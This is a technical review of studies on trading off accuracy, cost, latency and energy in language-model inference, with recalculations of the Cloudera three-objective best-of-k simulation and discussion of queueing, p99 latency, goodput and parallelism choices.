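Engineers sometimes drop an objective because it correlates closely with another, as Astekin, Tun and colleagues (2026) did in the main charts of *Engineering Sustainable Agents*. They tested small open models on five software engineering tasks, including writing code and finding security flaws. Each model ran in four arrangements, from a single plain query to a team of four agents, with two prompt styles and on three machines. They recorded accuracy, latency and energy use, which is part of the cost of running a model on one's own hardware.

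On average, the four-agent teams used 6.4 times as much energy as plain queries and took 6.1 times as long. Across all the combinations, the correlation between energy and latency was 0.987 on logarithmic scales. Astekin and colleagues therefore plotted accuracy against energy alone and concluded that optimising energy effectively optimises latency. They still used all three measures to recommend a configuration for each task and machine.

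The link is close because energy is average power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws roughly constant power uses energy in proportion to how long it runs. This is nearly the condition in the second proof, with energy in place of cost.

The size of the fronts supports the idea that the two measures behaved almost as a single objective. Astekin and colleagues compared 40 or 48 configurations for each of 15 combinations of task and machine. The three-objective fronts contained 66 configurations in total, or 4.4 per combination. If the objectives were independent, 40 candidates would give an average front of about 4.3 with two objectives and 10 with three. The comparison is rough, because accuracy also affects the size of the front. In code generation, for example, several configurations had perfect accuracy, and on two of the three machines one configuration dominated all the others.

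Even so, two measures can correlate highly across all configurations and still disagree near the front. Most of the variation comes from bad configurations that are both slow and wasteful. On log parsing, which turns raw system logs into structured records, four agents on the workstation took nearly 14 hours, while plain queries took about five minutes. Such extremes pull the correlation towards 1, but no one would choose them, and they give little information about the few good configurations a company has to decide between.

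The seven-configuration example can reproduce this effect. Across the seven, the correlation between cost and latency on logarithmic scales is about 0.65. Adding a wasteful copy of each configuration, with the same accuracy but 100 times the cost and latency, raises the correlation over all 14 to about 0.94. Each original dominates its copy, so the front does not change, and dropping latency as an objective still removes B, D and G from it.

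A correlation of 0.987 also leaves more room for the two measures to disagree than it seems to. The spread in one measure that the other does not predict is √(1 − 0.987²), or about 0.16 of the total. If latencies typically differ from the middle value by a factor of five, which is 0.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, they would typically differ from their predicted values by 0.16 × 0.7 ≈ 0.11 on that scale, or about 30%. That error is trivial compared with a 160-fold slowdown, but it is roughly as large as the difference between A and G.

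The study's own averages include disagreements of this kind:

- On code generation, plain queries had the best accuracy and the lowest energy, but a single agent was fastest. Someone using a chart of accuracy and energy would drop the single agent. The gap in time was small, though, and plain queries were faster on one of the three machines.
- On log analysis with the largest server, Qwen3-4B used the least energy, at 0.089 kilowatt-hours per run, and took 1,373 seconds. CodeGemma-7B used 0.142 and took 1,214 seconds.
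- Plain queries on the workstation used 0.082 kilowatt-hours per run and took 2,585 seconds. On one of the servers they used 0.132 and took 950 seconds.

The last case is the largest disagreement, and the difference in power draw explains it. Those figures imply that the workstation drew about 115 watts on average and the server about 500, so the workstation used less energy even though it was slower. The disagreement did not affect the fronts that Astekin and colleagues reported, because they computed a separate front for each machine. A company still choosing its hardware would need to measure both time and energy.

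### Edge devices and servers

In *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware*, Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues (2026) compared hardware by running small open models on an Nvidia Jetson AGX Orin, a compact low-power computer, and on a server with and without its graphics chip. The models answered 1,531 multiple-choice questions on academic subjects.

The server's graphics chip was the fastest option for every model, and the Orin used the least measured energy, so neither dominates the other. Running on the server's main processor alone was the slowest and used the most energy for most models, with no gain in accuracy. Like E in the example, it remains a poor choice when accuracy is added as a third objective.

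Khatib and colleagues measured the Orin's energy use at the wall socket, which covers the whole device. For the server, they counted only the main processor and graphics chip, leaving out memory, fans and power supply losses. This difference favours the server, which makes the Orin's advantage more credible but the exact size of the gap unreliable.

Their study also shows that a front can change depending on where latency is measured. The first results timed only the computation on each machine, and almost all the configurations on the accuracy–latency front ran on the server's graphics chip, while one ran on the Orin. A remote user also waits for the text to travel, so Khatib and colleagues added 30 and then 60 milliseconds per token to the server's times. They added nothing to the Orin's, which they treated as being next to the user. If a server needs 5 milliseconds per token and a local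 device needs 25, an added 30 milliseconds makes the server slower. With the delays included, the Orin became more competitive where speed mattered most, while the server stayed on the front for the more accurate models.

Khatib and colleagues chose these delays as test values rather than measuring them on a network. Adding the full delay to every token probably overstates the total delay for a long answer, because a connection can carry several tokens at once, and most of the travel time then counts only once. The researchers also sent one request at a time, so users never shared the server's chip.

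## The three-objective framework of Jung, Ricky and Chatni

In October 2025, Jung, Ricky and Chatni, researchers at the data software company Cloudera, built on the case against performance-compute curves by formulating an optimisation problem with accuracy, cost and latency as separate objectives. They use it to decide how many attempts a model should make at each request. Their results come from a simulation, so the accuracies and times follow from parameters they chose.

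### The cost, time and accuracy of k attempts

A model makes k attempts at a request, and the system returns the best one. The simulation draws the length of each prompt and answer from normal distributions (bell curves) that average 1,024 tokens for the prompt and 2,048 for the answer. One attempt's cost and time are

C₁ = c_in × L_in + c_out × L_out

T₁ = t_in × L_in + t_out × L_out

where L_in and L_out are the two lengths, c_in and c_out the prices per token, and t_in and t_out the seconds per token. For GPT-5, Jung and colleagues assume prices of $1.25 and $10 per million tokens and a writing speed of 200 tokens per second. An average attempt then costs 2.18 cents and takes 10.75 seconds.

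For k attempts the formulas are

C(k) = C₁ + C₂ + … + C_k

T(k) = (T₁ + T₂ + … + T_k) ÷ P

A(k) = the largest of A₁, A₂, …, A_k

P, the number of attempts the system can run at once, is four throughout. Aᵢ, the accuracy of attempt i, is a number between 0 and 1 that also comes from a normal distribution. The simulation repeats each case 300 times and averages the results.

A deployer sets a maximum cost, a maximum time and a minimum accuracy. The feasible set contains every k, up to 128, whose average results meet all three limits. Jung and colleagues define three scenarios this way.

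| Scenario | Maximum cost | Maximum time | Minimum accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: Essay feedback | $0.50 | 60 s | 93% |
| 2: Medical AI | $0.95 | 3,600 s | 98% |
| 3: Proposal writing | $0.65 | 1,800 s | 96% |

Jung, Ricky and Chatni describe the medical budget as high and the other two as low, although it is less than twice as large as either. They describe the third scenario's latency as flexible in the main text but strict in the appendix.

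The nine simulated models are named after real ones, but Jung and colleagues call them abstractions for simulation. The table gives each model's assumed accuracy on one attempt, with its standard deviation, and the average cost and time that the other parameters imply.

| Model | Accuracy of one attempt | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% ± 2 | 2.18¢ | 10.8 s |
| GPT-5 Mini | 92% ± 3 | 0.44¢ | 4.4 s |
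| GPT-5 Nano | 91% ± 4 | 0.09¢ | 2.2 s |
| Nemotron Ultra 253B | 93% ± 5 | 0.67¢ | 21.5 s |
| Nemotron H 47B | 92% ± 6 | 0.35¢ | 8.6 s |
| Nemotron Nano 9B | 91% ± 7 | 0.23¢ | 2.6 s |
| Qwen3-Max | 90% ± 4 | 0.58¢ | 17.2 s |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 89% ± 5 | 0.31¢ | 8.6 s |
| Qwen3-30B | 88% ± 6 | 0.22¢ | 4.4 s |

### Four rules for choosing k

The feasible set usually contains many values of k, so a deployer needs a rule for choosing one. Jung and colleagues compare four.

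Accuracy maximisation picks the feasible k with the highest average accuracy, regardless of how much money or time is left over. The cube rule multiplies accuracy by the unspent fractions of the cost and time limits, then picks the k with the largest product. The utopia rule expresses cost and time as fractions of their limits and picks the k closest to an ideal with perfect accuracy, no cost and no delay.

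The knee rule looks for the point where extra attempts start to bring much less accuracy for the money and time. It treats the results as a curve through three-dimensional space, traced out as k rises, and takes the k at which the curve bends most sharply. If p(k) is the point on the curve, with cost and time as fractions of their limits and accuracy as the shortfall from 1, the sharpness of the bend is

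κ(k) = |p′(k) × p″(k)| ÷ |p′(k)|³

where p′ is the direction and speed of movement along the curve, p″ is the rate at which that changes, and the multiplication sign stands for the vector cross product.

For GPT-5 in the essay scenario, the rules gave three different answers.

| Rule | Attempts | Accuracy | Cost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy maximisation | 16 | 97.7% | $0.349 | 43.1 s |
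| Knee | 8 | 96.8% | $0.174 | 21.5 s |
| Cube and utopia | 4 | 96.0% | $0.087 | 10.8 s |

Going from 8 attempts to 16 doubles the cost and latency and adds 0.9 points of accuracy. In the medical scenario the choices were much closer together, at 36, 32 and 28 attempts. GPT-5 needs about 28 attempts to reach 98% accuracy and the limits allow at most 43, which leaves only a narrow range of options for the rules to select from.

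Jung and colleagues draw two main conclusions from the nine models. The first is that small models can beat large ones by making more attempts. In the essay scenario, GPT-5 Nano reached 99% accuracy with 56 attempts, for $0.05 and in 30.1 seconds. It was more accurate than GPT-5 with 16 attempts, took less time and cost a seventh as much. In the medical scenario, Nemotron Nano 9B reached 100% for $0.117 in 33.5 seconds, while Nemotron Ultra 253B needed $0.479 and 386.9 seconds.

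They also conclude that the knee rule gives the best balance. They report that, compared with accuracy maximisation, it cut average latency by 63% and average cost by 58% and lost only one or two percentage points of accuracy. They still recommend accuracy maximisation for work such as medicine, where accuracy matters most.

The published parameters are enough to recalculate most of these results by hand. The recalculations below are not in the paper, and they support neither conclusion.

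### One limit does the work

For a single model, cost and time are both proportional to k. Each additional GPT-5 attempt adds 2.18 cents and 2.69 seconds, so time is a fixed multiple of cost. The curve of results therefore lies in a plane within the three-dimensional space, and a chart of accuracy against cost contains the same information. As in the case described in the previous section, adding latency leaves the accuracy–cost front unchanged.

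The cost and time limits each cap k, and only the lower cap matters. In the essay scenario, the time limit is at least as strict as the cost limit for all nine models. For GPT-5 the two are almost equally strict, since a 23rd attempt would exceed both. GPT-5 Nano reaches the time limit after 111 attempts, which cost 10 cents of the 50 allowed.

In the other two scenarios, the time limits have no effect. The slowest case in the simulation, Nemotron Ultra 253B making 128 attempts, takes 688 seconds, and the limits are 1,800 and 3,600 seconds. The cost limit caps k for GPT-5 in the medical scenario, and for GPT-5, Nemotron Ultra 253B and Qwen3-Max in the proposal scenario. The remaining models reach the simulation's ceiling of 128 attempts before they hit the cost limit.

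A deployer could therefore find every feasible set with two measures: accuracy and time for essays, and accuracy and cost for the other two. Jung and colleagues say their approach reveals feasible regions that simpler methods miss, but a third limit can only remove options, and here it removes none that the other two leave.

### A quarter of an attempt

The formula for time divides the total work by P, even when there are fewer than P attempts. With P at 4, it gives 2.69 seconds for a single GPT-5 attempt that takes 10.75 seconds, although extra capacity cannot speed up a single attempt in this way. A better approximation counts whole rounds, so that one to four attempts take one round and five to eight take two.

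| GPT-5 attempts | Cost | Time, published formula | Time, whole rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2¢ | 2.7 s | 10.8 s |
| 4 | 8.7¢ | 10.8 s | 10.8 s |
| 5 | 10.9¢ | 13.4 s | 21.5 s |
| 8 | 17.4¢ | 21.5 s | 21.5 s |

The two versions agree whenever k is a multiple of four, as it always is in the published results, so this error does not change the reported times. It does change the relationship between cost and time. With whole rounds, the second, third and fourth attempts add cost but no time. Someone who considered only accuracy and time would always run attempts in multiples of four, while someone who also considered cost might stop at two. Latency remains redundant for a single model, because a larger k never makes the answer arrive sooner.

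The formula also averages over the attempts, although a system that compares all of them must wait for the slowest. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) accounts for this by estimating the minimum latency from the length of the longest attempt. With the lengths that Jung and colleagues assume, the slowest of four GPT-5 attempts takes about 11.4 seconds instead of 10.8. The difference is small because they assume that answer lengths have a standard deviation of only 128 tokens. If the standard deviation were half the average length, the slowest of the four would take about 16 seconds.

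The choice of P matters more than either correction. A company that buys tokens from a provider can usually send all its attempts at once, subject to the provider's usage limits. Sixteen GPT-5 attempts would then cost the same 35 cents but take about 12 seconds instead of 43. Cloudera's *CAI AMP Inference Scaling Optimization*, the published code for the simulation, lets the user change P, but the paper reports results only for P = 4. A company that runs its own machines has to pay for the extra capacity or take it from other users, so cost and latency can move in opposite directions. The third objective would have been useful in a study that varied P as well as k.

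### Why more variable models win

The result for GPT-5 Nano depends on the formula for accuracy. If attempts have an average accuracy μ and a standard deviation σ, the best of k attempts scores on average

A(k) ≈ μ + σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.03 for 4 draws, 1.77 for 16 and 2.29 for 56. GPT-5 with 16 attempts gets 0.94 + 0.02 × 1.77 ≈ 0.975. GPT-5 Nano with 56 gets 0.91 + 0.04 × 2.29 ≈ 1.00, which falls to about 0.99 because no single attempt can score above 1.

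Nano beats GPT-5 because Jung and colleagues assigned it twice GPT-5's standard deviation. If both models had a standard deviation of 0.02, Nano would reach only 0.956 with its 56 attempts. It would need more than 1,000 attempts to match GPT-5's 0.975, which would cost about 90 cents, compared with 35 cents for GPT-5.

More generally, the formula favours inconsistent models. In the medical scenario, GPT-5 has the highest average accuracy of the nine models but the lowest score under accuracy maximisation, at 98%, while Qwen3-30B has the lowest average and scores 100%. The perfect scores are partly due to the cap at 1. For Nemotron Nano 9B, the assumed distribution puts about one attempt in ten at or above the cap, so the best of 52 attempts is almost always perfect.

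The formula also assumes a selector that always recognises the best answer. Real selectors don't, and Hariri and colleagues found that a majority vote often misses correct answers the model has produced. If the selector's scores have correlation r with the answers' true quality, the chosen answer's expected quality is roughly μ + r × σ × m(k). At r = 0.5, GPT-5 with 16 attempts gets about 0.958 and Nano with 56 gets about 0.954 after the cap. Nano overtakes GPT-5 only when r is close to 0.6.

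Selection also costs money, which the simulation leaves out. Suppose GPT-5 judges every attempt by reading the prompt and the answer, about 3,070 tokens per attempt. At its input price, judging 56 Nano attempts costs about 21 cents, more than four times as much as generating them. The total is about 26 cents, compared with 41 cents for generating and judging 16 GPT-5 attempts. Nano is still cheaper, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of 7. *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, which also studied best-of-N, did include the time spent scoring candidates in its latency measurements.

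It is also unclear what the accuracy of one attempt means, since an answer that is simply right or wrong cannot be 94% accurate. If 94% is the share of questions that GPT-5 answers correctly, the chance that at least one of four independent attempts is right is 1 − 0.06⁴, or more than 99.99%, and the calculation does not involve the standard deviation. The published formula makes more sense if accuracy is a quality score, as it might be for essay feedback. Even then, the results depend on how much quality varies between attempts, for which Jung and colleagues give no measurements.

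### Where the knees come from

The average benefit of another attempt shrinks steadily as the number of attempts, k, grows. In the essay scenario, the resulting smooth curve bends most sharply at four attempts or fewer for every model, but the knee in the simulation was at 40 attempts for GPT-5 Mini, 48 for Nemotron Nano 9B and Qwen3-30B, and 56 for GPT-5 Nano.

Looser limits move the bend to a higher k because each attempt then uses a smaller fraction of the budget. For GPT-5 Nano, the smooth curve bends most sharply at two or three attempts in the essay scenario and between 10 and 20 in the other two. In the simulation, the sharpest bend was at 56 attempts in all three scenarios.

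Sampling noise is the most likely explanation. Finding a bend means comparing successive gains in accuracy, which are small. For GPT-5 Nano at around 56 attempts, successive gains over steps of four attempts should differ by about 0.01 percentage points. With 300 trials at each k, the random error in that difference is about 0.14 points, so the sharpest apparent bend can be almost anywhere.

Two patterns in the results fit this explanation:

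- In the medical and proposal scenarios, the knees of the eight models other than GPT-5 fall on only four values of k: 48, 56, 64 and 68. Their prices and speeds differ several-fold, so their true knees should be more spread out. Jung and colleagues used a fixed random seed, which could have given each model the same pattern of lucky and unlucky draws.
- Accuracy maximisation chose 36 attempts for GPT-5 in the medical scenario. Forty attempts would have cost 87 cents, within the limit, and would have been more accurate on average. The simulation did test k = 40, because it is GPT-5 Mini's knee in the essay scenario.

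The knee rule failed for one model, Nemotron Ultra 253B, which can fit only 4 or 8 attempts into the 60 seconds of the essay scenario. Twelve would take 64.5 seconds, and two points do not form a bend. Jung and colleagues report this case and suggest using the cube or utopia rule when it happens. However, those rules barely respond to accuracy. They put it on a scale from 0 to 1, where going from 4 to 16 GPT-5 attempts adds only 0.017, while the cost rises by about half of its limit. In the essay scenario, they chose four attempts for every model.

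The headline savings of 63% for latency and 58% for cost don't match the published tables either. Because cost and time are both proportional to k, changing a model's k must change both by the same percentage. Averaged over the 26 cases that have a knee, the reduction is 36% for each. Adding up the costs and times first gives expensive and slow cases more weight, and the savings are then 36% for cost and 41% for latency. The headline figures are oddly close to the shares that remained, which were 64% of the cost and 59% of the latency, but that may be a coincidence.

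### The limitations that the paper admits

Jung and colleagues simulated language models instead of deploying any. They note that their simulations leave out factors such as how busy the chips are, competition for memory, and network queues, and they expect real systems to vary in ways that normal distributions do not capture. They propose testing the framework on records from working systems and extending it to cover energy, heat, safety, and groups of agents that call one another. They also suggest an adaptive version that would choose the model and number of attempts for each request based on its complexity and the system's load.

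These admissions concern only the simulation's realism. They omit the perfect selector, the unequal standard deviations and the noise in the knees, which affect the conclusions even if every parameter is accurate.

### Earlier systems with three objectives

Several earlier works had formulated inference optimisation to account for cost, latency and performance together, although Jung and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier research had done so.

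Engineers who served image classifiers faced this problem years earlier. In *INFaaS* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2019), a developer states the latency and accuracy that a request needs, and the system finds a cheap way to meet them by choosing among versions of a model that differ in design, software and hardware. The team made 166 versions from 21 models, with accuracies from 56.6% to 82.5% and response times from 1.5 milliseconds to 5.7 seconds.

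In one of their examples, tightening the latency limit changes which version of a classifier is cheapest. One version runs on ordinary processors, takes 200 milliseconds, handles five requests per second and has a relative cost of 1. Another runs on a specialised chip, takes 20 milliseconds, handles 100 requests per second and costs 3. For ten requests per second and a limit of 300 milliseconds, two copies of the slow version are cheapest, at a cost of 2. If the limit drops to 50 milliseconds, only the fast version meets it, at a cost of 3.

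Romero and colleagues also rated three uses of one face recognition model on accuracy, latency and cost, much as the Cloudera team later did with its scenarios. Tagging photos on social media, for example, needs high accuracy at low cost, but medium latency is acceptable.

Gunasekaran, Mishra and colleagues (2021) had already combined parallel attempts with three objectives in *Cocktail*, where they describe their task as optimising "cost, accuracy and latency". Their system sends each request to several different models at once and takes a weighted vote. It first looks for a set of models that meets the accuracy and latency targets, then saves money by dropping models that the vote doesn't need. They measured an ensemble's latency as the time taken by its slowest member, which avoids the averaging error in the Cloudera formula.

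They ran their tests on Amazon's cloud. The largest image model took 311 milliseconds, while an ensemble of ten smaller models running in parallel took 152. Across the sizes they tested, ensembles were up to 1.65% more accurate than single models, but on ordinary rented machines they always cost more. Using machines that Amazon rents out cheaply but can take back at short notice cut the cost of an ensemble by up to a factor of 3.3.

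*Cocktail* also shows that treating attempts as independent can be misleading. Gunasekaran and colleagues give the standard formula for the chance that a majority of independent models is right, which comes to about 90% for five models that are each right 75% of the time. The measured gains were far smaller, probably because different models tend to fail on the same images. Repeated attempts by one language model are likely to share mistakes too, but the Cloudera simulation treats them as independent.

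By 2022, the need to balance latency, accuracy and cost was familiar enough for a survey to treat it as a basic requirement. In *Deep Learning Workload Scheduling in GPU Datacenters*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2022) call this balance critical for the software that assigns work to chips.

The formal method also has a precedent in *CARIn* (Panopoulos, Venieris and Venieris, 2024), which treats running models on phones as a multi-objective problem and ranks configurations by their distance from a utopia point. Users can weight each objective, and the distance scales each objective by how much it varies across the configurations. This scaling avoids the problem that leaves accuracy with almost no effect on the result of the Cloudera utopia rule. The objectives include accuracy, latency, energy and memory but not money, so *CARIn* alone does not contradict the priority claim.

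Work on language models does contradict it. *A Declarative System for Optimizing AI Workloads* (2024) describes Palimpzest, a system that plans how to analyse a collection of documents by trading off running time, financial cost and output quality. One of its plans was 3.3 times faster and 2.9 times cheaper than the baseline and gave better results. In *Faster, Cheaper, Better*, Barker, Bell and colleagues tuned systems that look up documents before answering, searching for a Pareto front over cost, latency, safety and alignment. They posted their work in February 2025, eight months before the Cloudera paper.

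The closest precedent is *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, from September 2025, whose score for choosing a method already combined accuracy, token count and latency. With one model at a fixed price per output token, token count is proportional to cost in dollars. The Cloudera team kept its claim to be first in the revision of 16 November.

Jung and colleagues may have been the first to keep cost, latency and accuracy as three separate objectives when choosing how many attempts a language model makes, and then compare several rules for selecting among the resulting options. Unlike a single score, separate objectives let a deployer see the options before deciding how much a second is worth.

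### Three objectives across several models

The general argument for a third objective doesn't depend on this simulation. Wang and colleagues had already timed two equally accurate methods and found that one used fewer tokens while the other finished sooner. The simulation could not produce such a case within one model because it varied only k, which changes cost and time in the same direction.

Jung and colleagues chose the best k for each model separately and then compared the winners, so they never computed a Pareto front over all nine models. The Cloudera parameters for single attempts are enough to compute one without relying on a selector. On accuracy and cost, the front consists of GPT-5, Nemotron Ultra 253B, Nemotron H 47B and GPT-5 Nano. Adding time puts GPT-5 Mini on the front as well, because it matches Nemotron H's 92% accuracy in half the time, though it costs a quarter more.

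Comparing the models only on accuracy and time would keep Mini but drop both Nemotron models, because GPT-5 is faster and more accurate than Nemotron Ultra, and Mini is faster than Nemotron H and equally accurate. All five models remain only when accuracy, cost and time are compared together. A company that needed 92% accuracy within five seconds could choose only Mini from the nine models, but if it could wait ten seconds, Nemotron H would give it the same accuracy for less money.

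## Latency under load and in the slowest requests

In the Cloudera simulation, GPT-5 Mini fits a five-second limit because its average attempt takes 4.4 seconds. This result assumes that answers hardly vary in length. If the standard deviation of answer length were half the average, nearly four in ten answers would take more than five seconds. Reporting one average latency per configuration also hides the effect of load, because the same machine answers more slowly when more people use it.

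### Percentiles, promises and goodput

Engineers describe the spread of latencies with percentiles. Half of all requests finish within the median latency, 95% within the 95th-percentile latency, and 99% within the 99th-percentile latency, or p99.

Suppose a steady service takes 2 seconds for every request, while a variable one takes 1 second for 90% of requests and 11 seconds for the rest. Both average 2 seconds. The variable service has a better median (1 second versus 2) but a much worse p99 (11 seconds versus 2). According to the software company Modular, p99 matters most when users expect consistent speed or a contract guarantees it.

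Slow requests also affect a larger share of tasks than of requests. If an agent calls a model 20 times and the delays are independent, the chance that at least one call falls among the slowest 1% is 1 − 0.99²⁰, or about 18%.

A service-level objective turns a percentile into a promise, such as a first token within 300 milliseconds for 99% of requests. Goodput is the throughput that meets such a limit. Mirzaei and Mitra (2026), in *Scaling LLM Inference via Parallelism*, define it as

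goodput = requests completed per second × share of requests that meet the limit

A server that completes 10 requests per second, 60% of them on time, has a goodput of 6 on-time requests per second. A server that completes 5 per second, 99% of them on time, has a goodput of 4.95. The first server has the higher goodput but misses a target of serving 99% of requests on time. Goodput is a suitable measure when late answers have no value but do no further harm, but a company that has promised to meet such a target should first rule out every configuration that misses it.

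### Waiting in a queue

Long requests delay other users as well as the people who send them. Suppose requests arrive at random and one machine handles them one at a time, in order of arrival. Queueing theory gives the average wait before a request starts, in a result known as the Pollaczek–Khinchine formula:

wait = arrival rate × mean squared service time ÷ (2 × idle share)

Service time is how long the machine works on a request, and the idle share is the fraction of time it has no requests to work on. If requests arrive at 0.4 per second and take an average of 2 seconds each, the machine is busy 80% of the time and idle for 20%.

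- For the steady service, the mean squared service time is 4, so the wait is 0.4 × 4 ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 4 seconds.
- For the variable service, it is 0.9 × 1² + 0.1 × 11² = 13, so the wait is 0.4 × 13 ÷ (2 × 0.2) = 13 seconds.

Average latency, including service time, is 6 seconds for the steady service and 15 seconds for the variable one, although both machines do the same amount of work.

The formula squares the service time because a long job is more likely to be running when a request arrives and also has longer left to run. In the variable service, the eleven-second jobs are 10% of requests but take 55% of the machine's busy time. A new request has a 44% chance of arriving during one of them, with an average of 5.5 seconds left, and a 36% chance of arriving during a one-second job, with an average of half a second left. The job in progress delays the new request by 0.44 × 5.5 + 0.36 × 0.5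 = 2.6 seconds on average. If W is the average wait in seconds, an average of 0.4 × W requests are also ahead of it in the queue, and they take an average of 2 seconds each. Solving W = 2.6 + 0.8 × W gives an average wait of 13 seconds.

Reasoning models can behave like the variable service, with short reasoning on most questions and very long reasoning on a few. Two configurations with the same average compute can therefore have very different waiting times. Capping the reasoning can shorten the wait for everyone in the queue. If the company stopped the eleven-second jobs after 6 seconds, the machine would do 25% less work and the average wait would fall from 13 seconds to 2.25, but accuracy would drop on some of the questions that need the most reasoning.

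The table adds a machine that rents for $3.60 an hour and varies the arrival rate.

| Requests per second | Machine busy | Wait, steady service | Wait, variable service | Machine cost per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 40% | 0.7 s | 2.2 s | 0.50¢ |
| 0.3 | 60% | 1.5 s | 4.9 s | 0.33¢ |
| 0.4 | 80% | 4.0 s | 13.0 s | 0.25¢ |
| 0.45 | 90% | 9.0 s | 29.3 s | 0.22¢ |

Raising the rate from 0.4 to 0.45 cuts the cost per request by 11% but more than doubles the wait, while the compute per request stays the same.

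A limit on p99 latency restricts load much more than the same limit on average latency. The September 2026 survey *Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* uses a simpler queue in which service times follow an exponential distribution, with many short jobs and a few long ones. Average latency is then the average service time divided by the share of time the server is idle, so it is twice the service time at 50% load and 20 times at 95%. In that queue, p99 is about 4.6 times the average. With 2-second jobs, a 20-second limit on average latency would allow 0.45 requests per second, but the same limit on p99 would allow only 0.27, so each request would cost 67% more.

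The queue example fits a machine that serves one request at a time. Most language-model servers instead batch requests, and a new request can join the batch between tokens, so a short request does not have to wait for a long one to finish. The example is still a rough guide to a server whose batch is full.

### Cost per token at different loads

*Beyond Per-Token Pricing* (Patil, 2026) measured how load affects cost on real batching servers. The tests used three open models in two number formats, at seven arrival rates from 1 to 200 requests per second. Each request had 512 input and 256 output tokens, and each Nvidia H100 chip cost $6.98 an hour.

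Patil set the arrival rate, which sets the concurrency, or number of requests in progress. By Little's law, average concurrency equals the arrival rate multiplied by the average latency. In the variable queue above, that is 0.4 × 15, or 6 requests.

The table gives Patil's results for Llama 3.1 8B on one chip.

| Requests per second | Median time to first token | p99 time to first token | Cost per million output tokens |
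|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 54 ms | $7.60 |
| 5 | 44 ms | 713 ms | $1.54 |
| 10 | 49 ms | 85 ms | $0.79 |
| 25 | 114 ms | 259 ms | $0.37 |
| 50 | 418 ms | 995 ms | $0.32 |
| 100 | 2,561 ms | 5,011 ms | $0.31 |
| 200 | 3,748 ms | 7,437 ms | $0.31 |

Raising the load from 1 to 25 requests per second makes each token about 20 times cheaper, because the same rent covers many more tokens. Above 50 requests per second, the cost hardly falls and waits grow to several seconds. A company can control the load on each machine by choosing how many machines share the requests, so that load is part of the configuration.

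Patil also calculated the cost of guaranteeing a first token within 300 milliseconds and each later token within 50 milliseconds, both at p99. The highest tested rate at which Llama met these limits was 25 requests per second, at a cost 18% above the minimum. Mixtral 8x7B, a larger model that needs two chips, met them only up to 10 requests per second, at a cost 91% above its minimum. At 1 request per second, Mixtral cost $15.25 per million tokens, slightly more than the $15 Anthropic charged for Claude Sonnet 4.6 output.

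The 18% figure is probably too low for a service that runs all day. Llama's peak output of 6,238 tokens per second is about 24 requests per second, so the chip could not keep up with 25 for long. Patil measured 500 requests per run. At 25 per second they arrive in about 20 seconds, which is too short for a long queue to form. At 50 requests per second and above, the queue grows throughout the test, so the latencies in the last three rows partly depend on how long the test ran.

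The p99 figures are also noisy. With 500 requests, p99 depends on about the five slowest, and Patil attributes the 713-millisecond figure at 5 requests per second to a few outliers. When Patil repeated some runs three times, the cost varied by at most 0.3%, but the median time to first token varied by 8.7% at 50 requests per second.

Varying the length of requests did not make tokens more expensive in these tests. When Patil mixed short and long requests, the cost at 1 request per second stayed within 0.1% of the earlier figure, and throughput at 100 requests per second was higher than with equal lengths. Patil suggests that the server can fit short and long requests together more efficiently. This result concerns cost, and a server could keep its throughput while some users wait longer.

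The exact costs depend on how Patil ran the tests. The servers did not reuse cached prompts, although doing so cut the cost at 100 requests per second by 20% to 22% in a test where prompts shared the same openings. The single-chip costs assume that someone else rents the second chip in the machine, and they would double otherwise. On Nvidia's older A100 chips, cost varied with load by a factor of 7 to 11, compared with 17 to 36 on the H100s. A company that buys tokens pays the same price at any load, although its users may wait longer when the provider is busy.

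### The best parallel set-up for each workload

Latency also depends on how a company splits a model across its chips. Tensor parallelism, the method in Erdil's calculation, splits every layer across the chips. Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers, and each chip sends its output to the next.

Mirzaei and Mitra, who work at Dell, compared tensor parallelism with pipeline parallelism by running Qwen2.5-14B on eight Nvidia H200 chips. They tested each method alone and two hybrids. The server handled 128 requests at a time. Each request had 1,200 tokens in total, and the researchers varied how many of those were input.

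The pipeline set-up produced the first token soonest but wrote later tokens most slowly. The tensor set-up did the opposite, and the hybrids fell in between. Mirzaei and Mitra explain that reading a prompt involves large exchanges of data between chips, which slows the tensor set-up. Writing a token takes little arithmetic, but in the pipeline set-up each token must pass through all eight chips in turn.

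Which set-up finishes first therefore depends on the length of the answer. Suppose the tensor set-up takes 4 seconds to produce the first token and 20 milliseconds for each later one, while the pipeline set-up takes 2 seconds for the first and 40 milliseconds for each later one. Both finish a 101-token answer in 6 seconds. The pipeline set-up is faster for shorter answers and the tensor set-up for longer ones. In the experiments, the best choice moved from tensor parallelism through the hybrids to pipeline parallelism as the input made up a larger share of the tokens.

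The best choice also depends on how strict the latency limit is. With 1,200 input tokens, 2,800 output tokens and 256 requests at a time, the pipeline set-up had the highest goodput when the first token had to arrive within 5 or 10 seconds. When Mirzaei and Mitra relaxed the limit to 20 and 25 seconds, the hybrids and then the tensor set-up overtook it. The tensor set-up completes more requests per second, but more of them miss a strict limit, so the pipeline set-up has higher goodput only when its larger share of on-time requests outweighs its lower throughput. Longer prompts also favoured the pipeline set-up, especially under a two-second limit.

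That ranking is based only on whether each request's first token arrives on time. Every extra 10 milliseconds per token adds 28 seconds to a 2,800-token answer, which could easily outweigh a faster start. A user who needs the complete answer might therefore prefer the tensor set-up even under a strict limit on the first token. The experiments cover only one model and one serving program, so the points at which the ranking changes may not carry over to others.

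### Why published latency figures are hard to compare

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* distinguishes four quantities that researchers report as latency:

| Quantity | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Kernel time | The chip's calculation only |
| Model latency | The time from input on the chip to finished output |
| Request latency | Preparation, queueing and batching at the server as well |
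| Service latency | The trip over the network as well, as the user experiences it |

These can differ by a factor of ten for the same model on the same hardware. Throughput is also ambiguous. Offline throughput is the rate at which a machine completes requests when it always has a backlog, while online throughput is the rate at which it completes arriving requests on time. The survey gives the example of a system that handles 10,000 requests per second offline but only 3,000 when 99% of them must finish within 50 milliseconds.

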